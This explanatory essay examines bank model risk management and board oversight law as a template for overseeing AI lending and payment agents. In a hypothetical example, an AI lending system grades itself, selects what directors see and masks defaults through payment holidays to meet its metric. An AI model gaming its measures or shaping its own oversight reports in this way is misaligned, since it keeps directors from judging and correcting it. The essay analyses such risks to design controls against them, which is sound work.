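# Bank model risk management as a template for board oversight of opaque algorithms

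## What model risk management is and which rules are in force

Model risk management is how a bank keeps track of its quantitative models and limits the harm from models that are wrong or misused. The bank lists its models and ranks them by risk. It has staff test and criticize models they did not build, monitors how the models perform in use, and reports the results to senior management and the board of directors. This appeals to boards because it lets directors answer for calculations they could not check themselves.

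In the United States, model risk management took its present form in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with shorter, less demanding guidance that does not cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) or agentic AI (systems that take actions, such as placing an order or sending a payment).

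### A credit score and two ways it can go wrong

The bank guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. To produce a credit score, for example, a bank feeds a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history into a formula that its analysts have fitted to the records of past borrowers, and the formula estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The 2011 text, which survives in full as the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides every model into an input component, a processing component and a reporting component that turns the estimate into useful business information, in this case a number on a loan officer's screen.

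Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn that number into a lending decision. Suppose the bank lends $10,000 for a year, earns $800 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. At a default probability of p, the bank expects to gain 800(1 − p) − 6,000p dollars, which is zero when p is 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. A manager who wants no class of loans to lose money on average will tell loan officers to refuse applicants above that probability. Although the model supplies the estimate, people set the cut-off, decide on exceptions and are accountable for the loan.

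Now suppose the score puts an applicant at 8% when the true figure is 15%. The bank approves the loan expecting to gain $256, but it loses an average of $220 on loans of this kind. This is an example of the first of the two sources of model risk that the agencies named in 2011, a fundamental error in the model that makes its outputs inaccurate. The error can enter anywhere from design to implementation, through a bad theory, an unrepresentative sample, faulty input data or a coding mistake.

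The second source is misuse of a sound model. A bank may fit its score to salaried employees, for whom it works well, and then use it for the self-employed. Banks do this deliberately when they apply an existing model to a new product or market. They also do it without noticing when a recession changes how borrowers behave and the formula stays the same. A reviewer who checks only the formula and its original data can catch the first kind of fault but miss the second, because neither shows that the bank has started lending to a new group of customers.

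Both sources matter more when models depend on each other. The same default estimate may feed the loan decision, the bank's reserves for losses and its calculation of how much capital it needs, so one mistake affects all three. The agencies therefore wanted banks to look at model risk in the aggregate as well as model by model, and they kept that advice in 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrowed the definition of model risk. In 2011 the term meant the potential for adverse consequences of any kind to the bank, including damage to its reputation. The 2026 definition covers adverse financial consequences and omits reputation. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that it would drop reputational risk from its examinations.

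### Who does what

The 2011 guidance assigns each participant a role. For the credit score, the model owner would normally be the head of consumer lending, who is accountable for how the score is used and how it performs. Owners make sure that a model has been validated and approved before use. They also have to tell the control staff promptly about new or changed models and give validators whatever they need.

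Validators check whether the score performs as expected and where its limits lie. They should generally have no role in building or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. The FDIC text allows developers and users to do some of the validation, but only if an independent party critically reviews their work and adds its own checks. Validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and to escalate their findings. The control staff, which usually includes the validators, should be able to restrict a model's use. These arrangements should produce what the agencies call "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

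Internal auditors check whether the procedure as a whole works, rather than validating the score a second time. They check whether the list of models is complete, validations happen on time, and validators have enough standing in the bank to report bad news. Auditors who do some of the validation should stay out of the audit of the overall procedure, because they would be auditing their own work. Banks often call a similar arrangement the three lines: those who own a risk, those who control it, and the internal auditors who check both.

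Senior management runs the system. It sets policies, assigns competent staff, acts on the findings of validators and auditors, and reports regularly to the board. Under the 2011 text, the board was "ultimately responsible" but generally delegated execution. In 2026 the agencies kept the general advice that responsibilities should be clear, but they named no model owner and gave the board no specific duties.

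### From validation bulletin to replacement

The OCC issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997. On 30 May 2000 it issued a bulletin on model risk that concentrated on validation. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the joint text, presented that text on 4 April 2011 as an expansion of this earlier work. Besides testing its models, a bank now had to attend to how it developed them, how managers used them and who governed both.

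The text did not change after the FDIC joined in June 2017, but the agencies issued related documents. In March 2021 they asked banks about their use of AI, including governance and risk controls, and whether the rules needed clarifying (ABA Banking Journal, 2021). In April 2021 they issued a statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

In October 2025 the OCC first relaxed its approach, telling community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Examiners would not criticize a community bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided that the frequency suited its risks. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, to check whether it was working and whether the existing validation was sufficient. That review could simply confirm earlier work. Full validation was to follow "at some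 fixed interval", which the agencies left open. The annual review and full validation had evidently been confused in practice, since the OCC found it necessary to clarify the requirement. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* calls the change the first step in a broader review for banks of all sizes.

In the same month, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group that represents large lenders, wrote in a comment to the White House science office that the 2011 guidance was still an effective foundation, even for banks adopting AI. It complained that nobody had meaningfully updated the guidance in almost fifteen years and argued that clarifying it would lower the barriers to adopting AI.

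Six months later the agencies replaced the text altogether. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, the 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and the detailed booklet on model risk in the OCC's handbook for examiners.

### What changed in April 2026

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Guidance that sets out "supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards; no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
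| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve and the OCC; $1 billion in total assets at the FDIC, with exceptions | "Most relevant" above $30 billion in total assets, with exceptions |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 text is a regulation, but the 2011 guidance worked almost like one. Its cover letter told all banking organizations to make their policies consistent with its principles and expectations, and most of its instructions use the word "should". The 2026 text uses that word once. Elsewhere the agencies wrote that "sound practice involves" a step, or that banks "generally" take it.

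According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from insufficient management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has no list of its models can no longer object that the bank has departed from the guidance, and has to argue that the gap amounts to an unsafe practice. This is harder to show before anything has gone wrong. The OCC issued a new final rule on unsafe or unsound practices in August 2026.

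The $30 billion threshold is flexible. The agencies expect the guidance to be "most relevant" to banks above that size, but it can also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are numerous and complex, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. Other smaller banks use internal practices that suit their size and risks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the threshold as uniform, replacing a mix of approaches in which only the FDIC had set a figure.

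The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI, so a bank can use both covered and excluded models on a single loan application. For example, the guidance covers a machine-learning formula that estimates the probability of default, but not the language model that summarizes the applicant's bank statements or the AI agent that approves the loan and pays out the money.

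The only remaining "should" is in the same footnote, which states that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. Under a similar provision in the 2011 text, qualitative approaches outside its definition of a model were to undergo "a rigorous control process", whereas the new version lets the bank decide how rigorous the controls are.

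The agencies' reason is the pace of change, not the size of the risk. In the same document they wrote that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, which would put a large language model near the top. There is a fair practical case for waiting, since the previous text stood for fifteen years and detailed advice on AI agents written in early 2026 would have been out of date within months. But a bank that already uses an agent has federal guidance on validating the score and none on validating the system that acts on it.

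### What examiners do about AI in the meantime

Although the guidance excludes AI, examiners had begun to ask about it during routine visits by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the agencies' umbrella group had published a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

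The most detailed federal document is the OCC's examiner framework of 4 November 2026, which the agency released with its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). A presidential order of September 2026 introduced "super intelligence" as the term for what federal law had called artificial intelligence, regardless of how capable a system is. The framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners can use them to ask what a system is allowed to do, what happens if it fails, who can stop it, and what evidence shows that the controls work. The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers other models. The agency prepared the document with AI's help, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

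The framework covers much of what the agencies left unaddressed in April, but it is written for examiners and sets no expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) states that it contains no enforceable standards or requirements, and the law firm's summary of the components mostly lists things that a bank "may" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Nor does a bank have to treat AI as a separate category of risk or define a separate risk appetite for it. Morrison Foerster adds that the document shows what an examiner may look at. A bank that ignores it breaks no rule but may be badly prepared for its next examination.

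In April the agencies also promised to issue a public request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They appear not to have done so. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, lists no such request, and there was no news of one by early December. The list skips two numbers, one of them from the week after the promise, so this evidence is not quite proof. The OCC did publish a request for comment in September, but it concerns the related subject of risks from outside suppliers.

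### Estimates for managers and systems that manage

At the end of 2026, the fullest description of the model risk management procedure for American banks is a text that the agencies have withdrawn. The text in force is brief, carries no penalty of its own, and does not cover the systems that most need explaining to a board. Anyone who wants to use model risk management as a template has to work from both texts and ask how much of the older one depended on the kind of model it was written for.

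Model risk management was designed with models like the credit score in mind, which produce a number that a person then acts on. Many of the controls apply before the person acts. A manager can discount an estimate that looks wrong, add a margin of caution, compare the estimate with one from a second model, or stop using the original model while validators look for the fault. Misuse, one of the two sources of model risk, also presupposes a person who uses the model.

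An AI agent can read a loan application, set the interest rate and send the money before anyone has looked at an estimate, and there may be no separate estimate to look at. If similar systems set prices or allocate budgets, the managers who were supposed to question the model's output will learn what it did only afterwards. Model risk management was built for estimates that managers use, and it is unclear whether it can oversee systems that make the decisions themselves.

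## Deciding what the board answers for and what it delegates

A board of directors may meet ten times a year, while a large bank can have hundreds of models in use, so directors delegate nearly all the work of model risk management. The work they keep has to fit into a few hours but matter enough to justify calling them responsible. Supervisors and courts have differed on what a board may delegate, and have mostly assumed that human managers would do the delegated work.

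### The board's duties in 2011 and 2026

The FDIC text of the 2011 guidance makes the board and senior management jointly responsible for establishing a bank-wide framework for model risk. The framework sets standards for developing, using and validating models, and is part of the bank's broader risk management. Senior management then runs the framework, and the board oversees it.

The board approves the policies and reviews them every year. It receives regular reports on significant model risk, from individual models and in aggregate, and on whether the bank complies with its policies. Internal auditors also send the board their findings. Directors must then make sure the level of model risk is within their tolerance and "direct changes where appropriate."

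The board could delegate even some of these tasks. The agencies let "the board or its delegates" approve and review the policies, and let a delegated agent receive the audit findings. They offered no such alternative for the last duty, so on a strict reading, directors could hand almost everything to committees and executives but still had to set the limit on model risk themselves and act when the bank exceeded it.

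Suppose the directors decide that no more than 5% of new consumer lending may use models that validators have not approved for that use. Senior management reports that the figure has reached 9% because the bank has started lending to the self-employed using a credit scoring model fitted to salaried employees. The directors can halt those loans without knowing how the model works, but they need to be able to trust the reported figure.

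Senior management supplies that figure and, under the 2011 text, nearly everything else the board learns about models. Control staff send validators' findings to business users and senior management, so directors see them only if executives pass them on. Only internal audit reports to the board without going through the executives.

Of all this, the 2026 guidance keeps only the general advice about clear roles. The FDIC and the other two agencies now hold each "banking organization" ultimately responsible for its practices, where they once named the board, and they do not mention senior management either. They treat internal audit as an optional part of a bank's model risk management and do not ask auditors to report to the board.

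A bank may keep the old arrangement. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the new text gives banks considerable discretion and may even endorse the frameworks they already have. Directors of large national banks also have duties under the OCC's (2023) standards for their boards. They must require an effective risk governance framework, oversee management actively and exercise independent judgment. These standards were still part of the OCC's regulations in August 2026, but they concern risk in general and contain no instructions about models.

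### How other supervisors divide the responsibility

In the UK, a named executive answers for model risk alongside the board. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in *SS1/23* (2023) and put them into effect in May 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

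The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* gives the board more to do than the American text did. Directors set a "model risk appetite", which is roughly what the American agencies called tolerance. It has to include thresholds for acceptable errors and limits on how the bank uses models. The PRA also expects directors themselves to challenge the outputs of the most material models, so they have to understand what these models can and cannot do, the conditions in which the models work acceptably, and what the bank would do if the models stopped working well.

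This is demanding even for a credit score, and much more so for an opaque system. The PRA ties a model's operating boundaries to the range of data its developers used to estimate it. For a credit score, an analyst can describe that range to directors on one page, listing the incomes, occupations and years that the loan records cover. A large language model can also fall within the PRA's definition of a model, which includes qualitative outputs. But a bank that buys one seldom knows in any detail what data the supplier trained it on, so nobody at the bank can tell the directors when the model is operating outside the range of that data.

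The named executive must hold a Senior Management Function, a post at a UK bank that requires a regulator's approval. The bank chooses the most senior person responsible for the risks from its models and writes the duty into that person's formal statement of responsibilities. After banks commented on the draft, the PRA's *PS6/23* clarified that they may appoint more than one executive to this role. The suggested duties closely resemble those of senior management in the 2011 guidance. Model owners, developers and users keep their own responsibilities.

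Canada relies more on senior management as a group. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under it, senior management defines the roles, finds staff with the right skills and makes sure that reports on model risk reach the board. OSFI leaves the board's other duties to its general guideline on corporate governance.

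The Canadian guideline covers generative and autonomous AI. During the consultation, financial institutions asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarizing documents, from the strictest requirements. OSFI told them to decide by rating the risk of each application. The rating depends partly on the system's autonomy, and it determines how senior the approver must be. A bank could also use the rating to decide which systems need board approval, though OSFI does not require that.

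Singapore has chosen to regulate AI specifically. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They take effect a year later, and institutions may introduce them in phases. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and call for "clear accountabilities". CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that a bank also answers for AI that other companies develop or operate for it. The treatment of AI agents is unfinished, and Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

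The OCC examiner framework deals more directly with AI agents than any other American document, but it gives the least guidance on who must answer for them. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may" establish a risk appetite for AI, identify accountable executives, assign responsibilities and receive information on material uses. The wording does not specify which of these tasks belong to the board and which to management.

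### A responsible board, a named executive, or neither

The main reason to put the board in charge is its power. Directors can overrule the chief executive or change how the bank pays its managers, and most have no business line whose profits depend on a model. They are also well placed to weigh the combined risk when several departments rely on the same assumption. But they work part-time, many could not follow a validation report, and it is hard to hold any one person to a responsibility that a dozen people share.

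An executive has more time and staff than board members do, and knows whom to ask. The PRA's *Overview of the principles* justifies naming a responsible executive on the grounds that stronger accountability "should improve the engagement" of senior managers and boards. The PRA gives no evidence for this expectation, but it is plausible, because people who have formally accepted a duty have a motive to find out how it is being carried out. However, the executive may be blamed for models that other departments built and profited from, and may lack the standing to stop a model that the chief executive favors.

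The argument for naming neither is that banks differ. A regional lender with a handful of models can leave them to its head of credit, while a large bank may need a committee. This flexibility helps less when a bank has little experience with the technology. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the 2026 guidance leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves, especially those about agentic AI.

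The British combination looks strongest for opaque systems, because the executive has time to investigate and the board has the power to act on what it finds. Directors are still responsible for matters the guidance doesn't cover, because company law applies to them and places responsibility first with the board.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Most of the largest American companies, including the parents of several of the biggest banks, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's Court of Chancery described directors' duty of oversight in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. The court reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting legal violations to them. They are liable only if their failure to do so is sustained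 or systematic. The judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) shows how difficult it is to hold directors liable for failed oversight. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' case, because the directors had set up a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked. Directors breach their duty of oversight if they set up no system, or set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

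In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the same court allowed a lawsuit over this duty to go ahead. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. But according to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board had no schedule for discussing it, and managers' warnings about contamination never reached the directors. Directors have to make a good-faith effort at board level to monitor what is "mission critical", and for a company that sells only ice cream, that includes food safety.

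If an AI agent makes most of a bank's loans, its compliance with lending law is probably mission critical too. A board that never asked about it could not safely rely on manuals and managers' general briefings as a defense. In *Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery refused to extend the duty of oversight to directors who had failed to see the danger in subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk differs from ignoring a violation of law. Directors could therefore face a claim if the agent illegally discriminates between applicants, but probably not if it merely charges too little for risky loans.

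Delaware law is thus a poor substitute for the duties that the agencies removed. Model risk management mostly concerns the kind of loss at issue in *Citigroup*. A court also asks whether directors tried to inform themselves, whereas in the 2011 guidance the agencies asked them to keep the risk within a limit.

### Relying on a report that an AI system wrote

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on anyone else if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

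The protection has limits. The directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who had not read the agreement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk did not qualify as a report under the statute, which covers "good faith, not blind, reliance."

A report that an AI system writes and sends straight to the board does not fit these categories well. The system is neither an officer nor an employee, and Delaware's general definition of a "person" extends to companies and associations but does not mention software. Directors might argue that the report is one of the company's records. That argument is persuasive for a log of payments, but less so for the system's opinion that its own lending is sound. Directors might also treat the report as a statement by the supplier, which is a legal person and may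 well be an expert. But the supplier has probably never seen the bank's loans and may have disclaimed responsibility for what its product writes.

The safest approach is for an officer to check the report and present it as their own. The statute then applies as usual, but under *Van Gorkom* it is not enough for the officer to forward a document without understanding it. The system can report on its own performance, as executives always have, but directors need some independent reason to believe that the reports are accurate, such as a validator's comparison of past reports with the bank's accounts.

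Legal scholars differ on how much AI can help a board. Christopher Bruner (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Boards and the Future of Delaware Corporate Law*, argues that the duty of oversight may eventually require directors to use AI to monitor compliance, if it becomes so cost-effective that not using it would be unreasonable. Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, are more skeptical, arguing that technology does not remove conflicts of interest from companies, because people still select and control it.

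The two arguments are compatible if the monitoring system is separate from the lending system. A board has more reason to rely on a monitoring system that the risk department chose and configured than on one that came with the lending agent and that the head of lending oversees.

### When the system does senior management's work

Delegation works in the 2011 scheme because the executives who report to the board did not produce the estimates and can assess a model independently.

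Suppose a bank lets an AI system run its consumer lending. At first the system only sets interest rates and approves loans, while managers evaluate the results. Because it does this well, the bank gradually gives it more of the managers' work. The table lists senior management's main tasks from the 2011 guidance and shows what each becomes when the system performs it.

| Senior management's task | If the AI system performs it |
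|---|---|
| Establish policies and procedures | It drafts the rules that limit it |
| Assign competent staff | It decides how many people check it |
| Evaluate model results | It grades its own decisions |
| Review validation and audit findings | It decides which criticisms of it matter |
| Take prompt remedial action | It decides whether and how to correct itself |
| Report to the board | It selects what directors learn about it |

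An accurate report can also mislead the board. Suppose the directors have set a limit of 4% on defaults, and the system manages 10,000 loans. It reports 310 defaults, or 3.1%. Another 200 borrowers have also stopped paying, but the system has granted them payment holidays, so they do not count as being in default. Including them would bring the rate to 5.1%, which is over the limit. This can happen without any intent to hide defaults, because the system may have learned that payment holidays improve the measure by which the bank judges it.

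Human lenders have long used the same trick, and directors have always depended on managers who report on themselves. Having several people in senior management usually limits the damage. The finance director might notice that interest income has fallen, or the head of collections might complain about the payment holidays, and one of them tells the board. If a single system or copies of one model do all of these jobs, this accidental cross-checking disappears. The 2011 guidance includes a similar warning to banks to look out for models that share assumptions, data or methods.

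Managers also have something to lose. In *McDonald's* (2023) the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe the company a duty of oversight within their own areas. Shareholders can sue an officer who ignores warnings, and the board can dismiss that officer or withhold a bonus. An AI system owes no such duty, and although the bank can switch it off, that is hard if nobody left at the bank knows how to run the lending business without it.

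In some respects the system is easier to oversee than a human manager, because a bank can record everything the system does and rerun it on a past month's applications to see what it would have done under different instructions. But this only helps a board if somebody other than the system keeps the records and runs the tests.

The OCC suggests classifying systems partly by "transfer of agency". Under this approach, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. By the same reasoning, a system that can cut the validators' budget is a greater danger to the board's oversight than one that can only approve loans, even if the loan system handles far more money.

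### Possible repairs

The most obvious fix is to keep a human executive accountable for the system, as the PRA does for models. The board then still has an officer it can question and whose reports it can legally rely on. But the executive also has to know what the system is doing. If it makes 2,000 lending decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review one, reviewing them all would take almost 67 hours of work each day. The executive will therefore see samples and summaries, and the system may have prepared the summaries. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The board could blame an executive in this position for a failure, but the executive's oversight would give it very little protection.

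The executive needs to be close to what the OCC framework defines as a human "on the loop", someone who actively monitors a system and has, in Morrison Foerster's wording, the "authority and practical ability to intervene". For a lending system, that means having access to the accounts by a route the system does not control, a way to stop the system that does not rely on the system itself, and enough trained staff to keep lending afterwards. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine bank examination* that examiners already ask about such kill switches. A director could ask who last used the switch in a drill and how long the bank managed without the system.

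The validators could also report directly to a committee of the board. Their findings would then reach directors without passing through the system or the people who depend on it. Internal auditors already report this way. Since 2002, American law has also made the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing its outside auditor. The board committee could do the same for the head of validation, so that a lending system with control over budgets could not shrink the team that examines it.

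This repairs the flow of information better than an accountable executive can, but it does not fix the problems reported. The committee would still need someone to carry out the changes it orders and confirm that they worked. If it supervised this work itself, directors would drift into doing senior management's job, for which they lack the time and, in most cases, the training. And if the validators test the system only on records that the system has selected, they will report the same 3.1%, even with a direct line to the board.

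An outside reviewer has no career to protect inside the bank and may have seen similar systems elsewhere. OSFI accepts reviews by "objective third parties", and Delaware's statute protects directors who rely on an expert whom the company chose with care. The external auditor already examines the bank from outside, and the PRA expects the audit committee to receive a report at least once a year on how well the bank manages the risk of models used in financial reporting, early enough for the auditor to use it.

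The 2011 guidance, however, attached conditions to outside help. According to the FDIC text, a designated person inside the bank should be able to understand and evaluate the outsiders' results, and has to follow up on the problems they find. A bank that has replaced its lending managers and analysts with an AI system may no longer employ such a person. If it gave the reviewers' report to the system to evaluate, the system would be judging a review of itself. A lending system can also change a great deal between outside reviews.

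None of these repairs is enough alone, but they fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. The executive can act at once but may be badly informed. Validators with their own line to the board can correct the executive's information, and an outside reviewer can check whether the validators have come to trust the system too much. All three depend on the bank keeping some people who understand lending well enough to challenge the system's decisions. The bank will be tempted to cut that cost, since saving on such people was probably one of its reasons for buying the system.

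The board can protect the arrangement through the policies it approves. Those policies could let the system set prices and approve loans, but forbid it to change its own limits, allocate money or staff to the people who check it, close their findings, or decide what goes into the board's papers. Directors don't need to understand how the system works to set such a rule, but they do need to know which systems the bank has and what each one is allowed to do.

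## Listing the systems and ranking them by risk

Directors can only set rules for systems they know about, and they learn about them from the model inventory. If a system is missing from the inventory, validators will not test it and the board's limits will not cover it. Which systems are listed depends on the definition a bank uses, and the definitions American banks have used were written for systems that produce estimates.

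### What belongs on the list

Small differences in wording between the 2011 and 2026 definitions of a model take whole classes of tools off the list. According to the FDIC text of the 2011 guidance, a model could apply mathematical as well as statistical, economic or financial theories, and its inputs could consist entirely of expert judgment if its output was quantitative. In 2026 the FDIC and the other agencies limited the term to "complex" methods, without defining complexity, and dropped the references to mathematical theories and expert judgment. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

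A bank's finance department might use a spreadsheet to estimate next year's losses on $2 billion of consumer loans, multiplying the balance by last year's loss rate of 1.5% to get $30 million. Under the 2011 definition this is arguably a model, because it applies an assumption (next year will resemble last year) to data and produces an estimate, but under the 2026 definition it is simple arithmetic. If the loss rate rises to 2.5%, the bank loses $50 million, which is $20 million more than it set aside, even though the multiplication was correct.

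Because the exclusion depends on the arithmetic and not the software, a spreadsheet that runs a statistical regression may still qualify as a model. Some banks track simpler spreadsheets separately. RMA, an association of risk managers, questioned 53 financial firms for its *Model Risk Management Survey* (2023), which has a separate category for "critical calculators, end-user computing tools, and key spreadsheets."

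A fraud score is an easier case, because both definitions cover a machine-learning formula that estimates the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. But a bank may combine the score with fixed rules, such as one that blocks any payment above $5,000 from a new phone. The 2026 definition does not cover that rule. A bank that follows the wording closely could validate the score and never test the rule, although the two together decide which payments go through.

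The third system is an AI agent that approves payments to the bank's suppliers. It reads an invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery note, then either pays or asks the supplier for a correction. Its output is a payment or an email, and neither is an estimate. The language model inside the agent arguably belongs on the list, because it calculates a probability for each possible next word, which is a quantitative estimate of a kind. But the bank's risk depends just as much on the agent's instructions, the accounts it can access and the amount it may spend, none of which produces an estimate. The 2026 guidance excludes agentic AI, so this difficulty does not arise under it.

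The British definition fits the agent better because it accepts qualitative outputs, but it too depends on how a system processes data. Of the 65 banks, insurers and other institutions in PwC's *Model Risk Management in 2024* (2025), 88% also named the processing method as a criterion for what counts as a model, and none named the use of the output in business decisions.

A bank could fix this by adding a second criterion for listing a system. A system would qualify if it produces an estimate that people rely on, or if it can affect the bank's money or customers without a person's approval. The spreadsheet qualifies under the first criterion and the agent under the second. The fraud score qualifies under both if it blocks payments automatically, and the fixed rule now qualifies too.

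### What an entry should record

The 2011 guidance called for one designated party to keep a firm-wide inventory, even if each business line had its own, and to include models under development and recently retired ones. Retired models belong on the list because loans approved using an old credit score can stay on the books for years. The agencies also suggested what to record about each model. In 2026 they called a comprehensive inventory "common industry practice" and asked only for enough information to understand the risks.

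The OCC examiner framework adds fields that suit an agent. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document what a system can do, which data and systems it can access, who or what may invoke it, and when a person must review or suspend it. The inventory may link these boundaries to the system's owner, its origin and how autonomous it is. The table combines both sets of fields in an invented entry for the payments agent.

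| Source | Field | Entry for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 guidance | Purpose and expected use | Pays routine invoices, about 60 a day |
| | Restrictions | No payroll, no taxes, no new suppliers |
| | Inputs and components | Invoices, orders, delivery notes; an outside company's language model |
| | Outputs and their use | Payments; emails to suppliers |
| | Condition | Works properly; last update 3 November; no exceptions to policy |
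| | Responsible people | Head of accounts payable (owner); lead developer; lead validator |
| | Validation dates | Last in March 2026; next in March 2027 |
| | Expected period of validity | One year, or until the language model, instructions or permissions change |
| OCC examiner framework | Permitted actions | Pays up to $10,000 per invoice; cannot change suppliers' bank details |
| | Data and system access | Purchasing records and one payment account; no customer data |
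| | Who or what may invoke it | Accounts staff; any invoice that reaches the shared mailbox |
| | Degree of autonomy | Acts alone up to $10,000; a person approves larger payments |
| | Grounds for suspension | Two payments to a wrong account within a week |

Just filling in the entry can expose problems. Here, when the bank records who may invoke the agent, it finds that anyone who can email an invoice can trigger it, including a fraudster. The bank might then decide that the agent should open invoices only from known suppliers.

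For a credit score, the period of validity can end on a set date, which is a reasonable guess at when the data will be too old. But an agent can change overnight if the supplier updates the language model or an engineer rewrites the instructions, so its entry needs both a date and a list of events that would end the period sooner. The OCC framework similarly suggests a new risk assessment after any material change.

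Each system's owner has to be a person. A good test for a director to try comes from an opinion piece in American Banker: could the bank name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function", without first making a phone call? The test takes a minute and needs no technical knowledge.

A validator should also compare the entry with the agent's actual permissions. Suppose an engineer lets the agent edit the supplier register during a test and forgets to withdraw the permission. The agent can now change bank details, but the inventory still lists it as unable to. This problem doesn't arise with a credit score, which has no permissions.

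### Ranking by materiality and ranking by agency

A bank cannot examine every system equally closely, so it ranks them. Under the 2026 guidance, it ranks models by materiality, which combines a model's exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it in dollars, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Models whose purpose is to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally rank higher than others.

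The bank weighs materiality together with inherent risk, which depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The agencies give no formula for combining the two. Materiality matters more in practice, because a bank may limit its work on an immaterial model to identifying it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material.

Under the OCC examiner framework, a bank may rank AI systems by the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, and give less weight to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple "rules-based" agent could rank as riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool. That agent would not count as a model under the April guidance unless some statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its rules.

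To compare the two schemes, suppose the fraud score screens $5 billion of card payments a year and the payments agent spends $60 million. The April guidance excludes the agent and probably the spreadsheet, but its ranking method can still be applied to them.

| System | Rank by materiality and inherent risk | Rank by consequence, agency and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | 1: large exposure, manages a financial risk, complex | 2: blocks payments by itself, but staff can release them |
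| Loss spreadsheet | 2: large exposure, used in financial reporting, simple | 3: takes no action, and accountants review the result |
| Payments agent | 3: small exposure, administrative purpose, complex | 1: sends money that may be hard to recover, with no approval below $10,000 |

Both schemes leave a lot to judgment, so a reviewer could defend a different order. But moving the agent from last place to first makes sense because its mistakes cause losses immediately.

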